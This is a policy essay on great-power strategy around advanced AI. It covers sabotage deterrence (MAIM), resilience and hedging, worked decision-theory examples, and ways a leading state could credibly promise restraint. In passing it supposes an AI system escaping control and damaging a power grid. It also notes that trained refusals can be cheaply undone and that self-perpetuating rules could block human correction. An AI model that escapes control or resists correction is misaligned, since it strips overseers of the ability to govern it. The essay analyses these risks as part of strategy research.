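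Anonymous sabotage fits badly with the rest of the proposal, however, because early attacks are meant to warn a state that it has come too close to a red line. An anonymous attack doesn't reveal who objects or what would satisfy them, and the victim may mistake it for an ordinary technical fault. There may also be more than two countries involved. If Russia disrupted an American project and Washington blamed Beijing, the United States and China would begin to escalate against each other.

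A saboteur may not need to retaliate, but the victim might choose to, and fear of this could deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens them, and hides their progress. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Everyone else would have less information about the leading project and more reason to assume the worst. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's Frelinger and Mueller also want AI systems that can withstand attack, but as a way to calm the race.

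### How robust is MAIM?

MAIM's threat fails if rivals can't see the project, can't disrupt it or don't dare to, and a state that had counted on the threat may have neglected other protection. Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that all three of his premises hold. Becoming certain of any one of them would raise that to only 36 or 42 per cent.

The regime also rewards acting first, even though the target is a research project rather than a retaliatory force. The pressure grows as the leader gets closer to superintelligence because, as Mazarr and his colleagues argued, a leader that succeeds could block any further sabotage. This gives the leader a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to attack while it still can. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, so each considers attacking before then. The escalation ladder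 can slow this down only if there is time to climb it step by step.

MAIM depends more on observation than nuclear deterrence does. A submarine crew can retaliate for an attack that nobody predicted, but a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. If Rendall and colleagues are right, better observation also carries a risk, because clear proof of a recursion would be the most likely thing to start a war. The leading state would have to understand this and stop before its rival saw that proof.

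| Feature of AI development | MAIM is strongest if | MAIM is weakest if |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Rivals can tell what large sites are computing | Developers disguise sites or keep their methods secret |
| Speed | Recursion takes a year or more | Recursion takes weeks |
| Concentration | Leading projects need a few giant data centres | Many small sites or a few chips are enough |

At the end of 2026, the largest AI projects still use enormous data centres that satellites can find. Nobody knows how long a recursion would take, and the agreements that Washington and Beijing reached in the autumn set no red line for one. AI projects may also not stay concentrated in such large data centres. A commenter on Delaney's essay assumes that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost a billion dollars would cost about $4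 million five years later, and a government could hide a project of that size almost anywhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about verification. As dangerous projects come to need less computing power, inspectors lose the ability to find hidden sites well before they lose the ability to track new chips, because so few factories can make the chips. That favours Abecassis's earlier red lines over one drawn at recursion, but tracking new chips would still miss those that have already left the factory.

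## Proposals based on resilience, hedging and restraint

MAIM works only if a government notices its rival's AI project in time to sabotage it. Some strategists prefer to assume that the government won't notice in time, so they want states to prepare for surprises they can't foresee, or to convince rivals that they would not use a breakthrough to dominate anyone.

### Surviving the arrival of AGI

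Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on Cold War ideas about nuclear forces that could ride out an attack. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. It would also develop ways to counter new weapons that AI might give an adversary, so that one who got ahead would gain less from aggression. The goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and to have as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

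A government that expects to survive coming second in a technology race has less reason to cut corners on safety or to attack a rival that is about to win. But the strategy would fail if the winner could disarm everyone else within weeks, because the countermeasures would come too late.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies mainly on resilience but adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and its ability to identify attackers, and would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. It would also disperse and defend its AI facilities, strengthen cybersecurity and infrastructure, and prepare the public and essential services to keep working when systems fail.

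These preparations are broad because Mazarr expects a long series of smaller dangers more than a single bid for world domination. For example, a terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might escape control and damage a power grid. Better disaster recovery would help in either case, so the spending would be useful even if no state ever tried to dominate the others. Against hostile states, Mazarr wants an equivalent of the nuclear second strike, an ability to retaliate by many different means that no attacker could expect to eliminate.

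His strategy assumes gradual, uneven progress, which is more likely for weapons that need factories than for software. He also does not fully resolve the tension between his two aims of reassuring China and making sure the United States never falls far behind, because Chinese leaders may notice the investment in keeping up more than the reassurance.

### Protecting AI projects

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A government can hide facilities, defend them, or spread the work over many sites, some of them in allied countries, so that no single loss is crippling. It has to protect data centres from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from assassins and bribes. Partial protection may achieve little,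 because an attacker can choose whichever target is still weak.

Mueller's proposals include striking an adversary's offensive capabilities before it can use them, which carries much the same risk of escalation as MAIM. The purely defensive measures are safer, but they cost money and may slow research. Private companies own most American AI, and Mueller expects them to resist such sacrifices if they doubt the danger. AI may reduce part of the cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that leading projects could use so many AI systems to find and fix bugs that even a determined state would struggle to sabotage the projects.

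Hardening might well alarm a rival. If the rival was counting on sabotage as a last resort against a project that threatened its survival, hardening would remove that option, and it could look like preparation to dominate. The scenario in AI Futures' *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately keep one another's computing power vulnerable to destruction.

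Mueller replies that most protective measures provide little offensive power, so they threaten rivals less than conventional military forces do. This is true of a backup data centre or a better firewall. But a project that nobody can interrupt can also go on designing weapons, so the argument is more convincing if both sides can protect their projects, or if each has some idea of what the other's projects are for.

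There is also less time than Mueller expected. In 2025 he did not think AGI would arrive before the 2030s, and he assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Security patches and emergency plans could be ready by then, but a network of new, dispersed data centres probably could not.

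### What a hedge is worth

In his newsletter *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark (2026) summarises a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action". Since nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold, the United States would spend money now to keep its choices open. For instance, it would develop technology to verify agreements that nobody has negotiated yet, track computing power at home and abroad, and write emergency plans.

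Whether such a hedge is worthwhile depends on what the state must give up for it. Suppose a nuclear state must choose a posture without knowing which of three futures it will face: no breakthrough, a rival that can find submarines, or a rival that can cut the links that carry launch orders. The table gives invented losses for each posture, where 0 is best. The last column gives each posture's largest regret, which is the biggest gap between its loss and the smallest loss available in the same future.

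| Posture | No breakthrough | Submarines found | Command links cut | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines only | 0 | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Diverse forces | 15 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Launch on warning | 30 | 40 | 90 | 50 |

The smallest losses are 0 if nothing happens, 25 if a rival finds the submarines and 40 if the links fail. A submarine-only force has its largest regret, 100 − 25 = 75, if a rival finds the submarines. Launch on warning has its largest regret, 90 − 40 = 50, if the links fail. Diverse forces have a regret of 15 if nothing happens and are the best choice in the other two futures. A government that follows the minimax regret rule, which keeps the largest regret as small as possible, therefore chooses diverse forces.

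If diversity costs 65 more in every future, its losses become 80, 90 and 105. The smallest losses are then 0, 40 and 60, and the largest regrets are 60 for submarines, 80 for diversity and 30 for launch on warning. Launch on warning now wins only because diversity has become so expensive, and it is exactly as dangerous as before. The switch happens once diversity's extra cost exceeds 17.5.

The rule also ignores probabilities. At the original prices, if the two breakthroughs are equally likely and each has less than a 12 per cent chance of happening, buying only submarines gives the lowest average loss, so a government that trusted its forecasts would do that.

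Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible before anyone weighs other trade-offs. In the example with expensive diversity, a government might rule out launch on warning because it could start a nuclear war by mistake. Minimax regret would then favour relying on submarines alone, which leaves the state defenceless if a rival can find them. If the government rules that out too, diversity is the only choice left, whatever it costs. The principle protects against risking catastrophe to save money, but a government that applies it strictly needs to find cheaper forms of diversity.

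*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive one. Suppose AI would add 10 per cent a year to each of two economies of equal size, but accidents and misuse reduce one's growth by 5 points. The other spends 1 point on resilience and loses only 2 to accidents and misuse. After twenty years the resilient economy is about 46 per cent larger than its rival. After three years the difference is only 6 per cent, so the argument is much weaker for a government that expects the AI race to be over by then.

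### Threats and rewards

Mueller thinks threats of retaliation may be cheaper than protecting everything. But a threat to respond in kind could fail, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, which he compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rivals would have to believe it.

American and Chinese nuclear weapons already make a large, open attack on either country's data centres extremely risky. They do much less to deter a small cyberattack that the attacker can deny. Putting AI facilities near civilians would make escalation look more likely, but it is the reverse of what MAIM recommends and would endanger many more people. Mueller would rather improve the ability to identify attackers, because that strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

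Reassurance makes not attacking more attractive. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war partly because they were desperate about their strategic position. To keep Chinese leaders from becoming similarly desperate, the United States could share some AI technology with China, develop some of it jointly, or be more open about its plans. Such offers work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, because a single large reward gives the recipient little reason to keep its side of the bargain afterwards.

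Combining these approaches is difficult. A state cannot make its AI projects as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and technology that it shares to reduce suspicion may help the rival attack. Mueller also points out that China may prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and use them better. China would then have little reason to attack, although very good security against theft might give it a reason to do so.

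Mueller also recommends that a leading state avoid exaggerating the military potential of AGI. This would require almost no resources, but AI companies attract investment by making large claims, and Mueller thinks those claims are heard more widely than the government's statements.

### Can a leading state prove that it will hold back?

The hardest case for reassurance is a state that may soon be able to impose its will on everyone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are unsure whether AI will make such an advantage possible, but they worry that adversaries might believe it will and start a preventive war.

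Two problems, which Patell and Guest call power shift and type shift, make any assurance hard to believe. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can push back, so its present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and because great power may corrupt the current ones.

Their formal models show which signals could work. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it. An aggressive United States would gain 50 from doing so, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival doesn't know which kind it faces.

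The United States might try to prove its good intentions by accepting a large up-front cost, known as a "sunk cost". A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also be able to dominate its rival later. Any cost high enough to discourage the aggressive government would therefore also discourage the restrained one. Costs that come later, but that the state must bear whatever it does, have the same flaw.

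A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word works better. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government will hold back, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. The usual penalty is damage to a state's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be nearly large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, and a dominant state would no longer depend much on other countries' goodwill.

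Changing intentions weaken even an adequate promise. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if

chance that a restrained state turns aggressive ≤ cost of war / cost of being trampled.

With the numbers above, the limit is 10 per cent. If American retaliation raised the rival's losses in a war from 10 to 60, the limit would be 60 per cent. A rival therefore needs less reassurance when a preventive war would hurt it more.

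Uncertainty also makes it easier to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to trample others. The combined risk is about 19 per cent, which is too high if the rival will tolerate only 10 per cent. If American assurances cut the last estimate to 20 per cent, the combined risk falls just below that limit. The United States would only have to make the worst outcome seem less likely, not prove its good intentions. The assurances may not need to be permanent, since the rival may expect to catch up.

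### Rules for governments and AI systems

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures that the United States could start soon. Diplomacy is the easiest, though private assurances prove little because they require no sacrifice. Regular talks can at least show a rival whether American aims are changing. A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but they may leave before the advantage arrives, or behave differently once it does.

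Developers could also write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. A system that reliably refused to help attack another country would be a much stronger guarantee than a promise from its owner, who could not use it for that purpose. But current training methods don't make refusals that reliable, and anyone with access to the model itself can cheaply undo them. Even a system that refused every dangerous request might help build a successor that did not, or make an apparently harmless discovery that others turned into a weapon.

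Developers could try to make each system pass the rule on to its successors. Patell and Guest warn that this would be difficult and risky. It might prevent people from correcting a badly designed AI, and someone could use the same technique to lock in a harmful rule. A rival would also need to confirm that the United States had no other powerful AI hidden, which raises all the problems of verifying AI treaties.

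The US Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order by requiring the president to consult it before using force against another state, or by reducing the secrecy around weapons developed with AI. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A disarming strike by automated systems might meet neither condition. Existing law on covert action also has exceptions that could keep much of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

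Such reforms could worry the rivals they were meant to calm. If Washington suddenly tightened its rules for weapons developed with AI, Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. The risk should be smaller if Congress acts early, as part of a general reform.

The measures apply mostly to the government, although private companies are building the technology. Patell and Guest think this limitation matters less than it seems, because the government could buy or take over what the companies develop, and rivals may see little difference between the companies and the government. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

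### Deposits and weapons that lock themselves

If modest measures are not enough, a leading state could hand over something valuable that it would lose by breaking its promise. Money would be a poor deposit because AI may make the leading state vastly richer. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, a deposit worth 3 per cent of national income today would be worth only 0.3 per cent. The state could also wait until it got the deposit back and then attack.

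Patell and Guest prefer an arrangement based on computer chips. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recapture them during the attack, but it would then have to succeed against two targets at once. The arrangement would also leave a large part of American AI in foreign hands, which conflicts directly with the aims of AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium.

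Another idea is the "active shield", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. It is a weapon with a lock that lets it work only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to trust that the lock was genuine, that most of the owner's arsenal had one, and that nobody could defeat it by deception. An owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

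Missile defence shows how hard the lock would be to design. A true active shield would have to recognise when its owner had struck first and let the retaliating missiles through. It is hard to imagine a government accepting that. A simpler lock could disable a weapon when it enters a certain area. But a nuclear missile that cannot enter enemy airspace cannot retaliate either, so such a lock is mainly useful for weapons a state does not need for deterrence.

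A state could also agree that an attack by its own forces would automatically disable some of its key assets, such as military data centres. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A technical mechanism would not need other governments to recognise it, but an enemy that faked the trigger could disarm the state that installed it.

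Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. They include the mechanisms in case preventive war seems close and every other assurance has failed.

### What the leader gains from restraint

A leading state may see no reason to restrain itself. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where waiting offers no protection from a shared disaster, a higher risk of catastrophe leads competitors to rush ahead under a wider range of conditions. Sharing enough of the prize removes the incentive to rush. This is an argument for the leader to make binding promises to share the benefits of AI, as well as not to attack anyone.

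Critics may also regard reassurance as an undeserved concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would offer it for its own benefit, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They point out that the country sometimes chose nuclear forces during the Cold War that favoured stability over the ability to win a nuclear war.

The strength of this reply depends on how much a war would harm the leader. Suppose that being able to trample its rivals is worth 50 to an aggressive leader, and that a binding promise not to do so would remove all risk of a preventive attack. If the harm from a war would be only 10, the leader should make the promise only when the chance of an attack is above 83 per cent. If the war would be nuclear and the harm 500, a 9 per cent chance is enough. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for a leader that cares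 only about its own interests because its rival can do it serious harm.

A true disarming capability would remove that ability. Dispersed data centres and well-trained emergency services would not help a state whose rival could destroy its nuclear forces at will, and the rival could then break its promises without fear. Mazarr argues that this is unlikely to happen. Frelinger and Mueller would keep working on countermeasures. Patell and Guest admit that the available mechanisms would probably not fully reassure adversaries who are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A leading state therefore has the most reason to bind itself while its rivals' deterrents still work, which is also when those rivals have the most power to insist on it.
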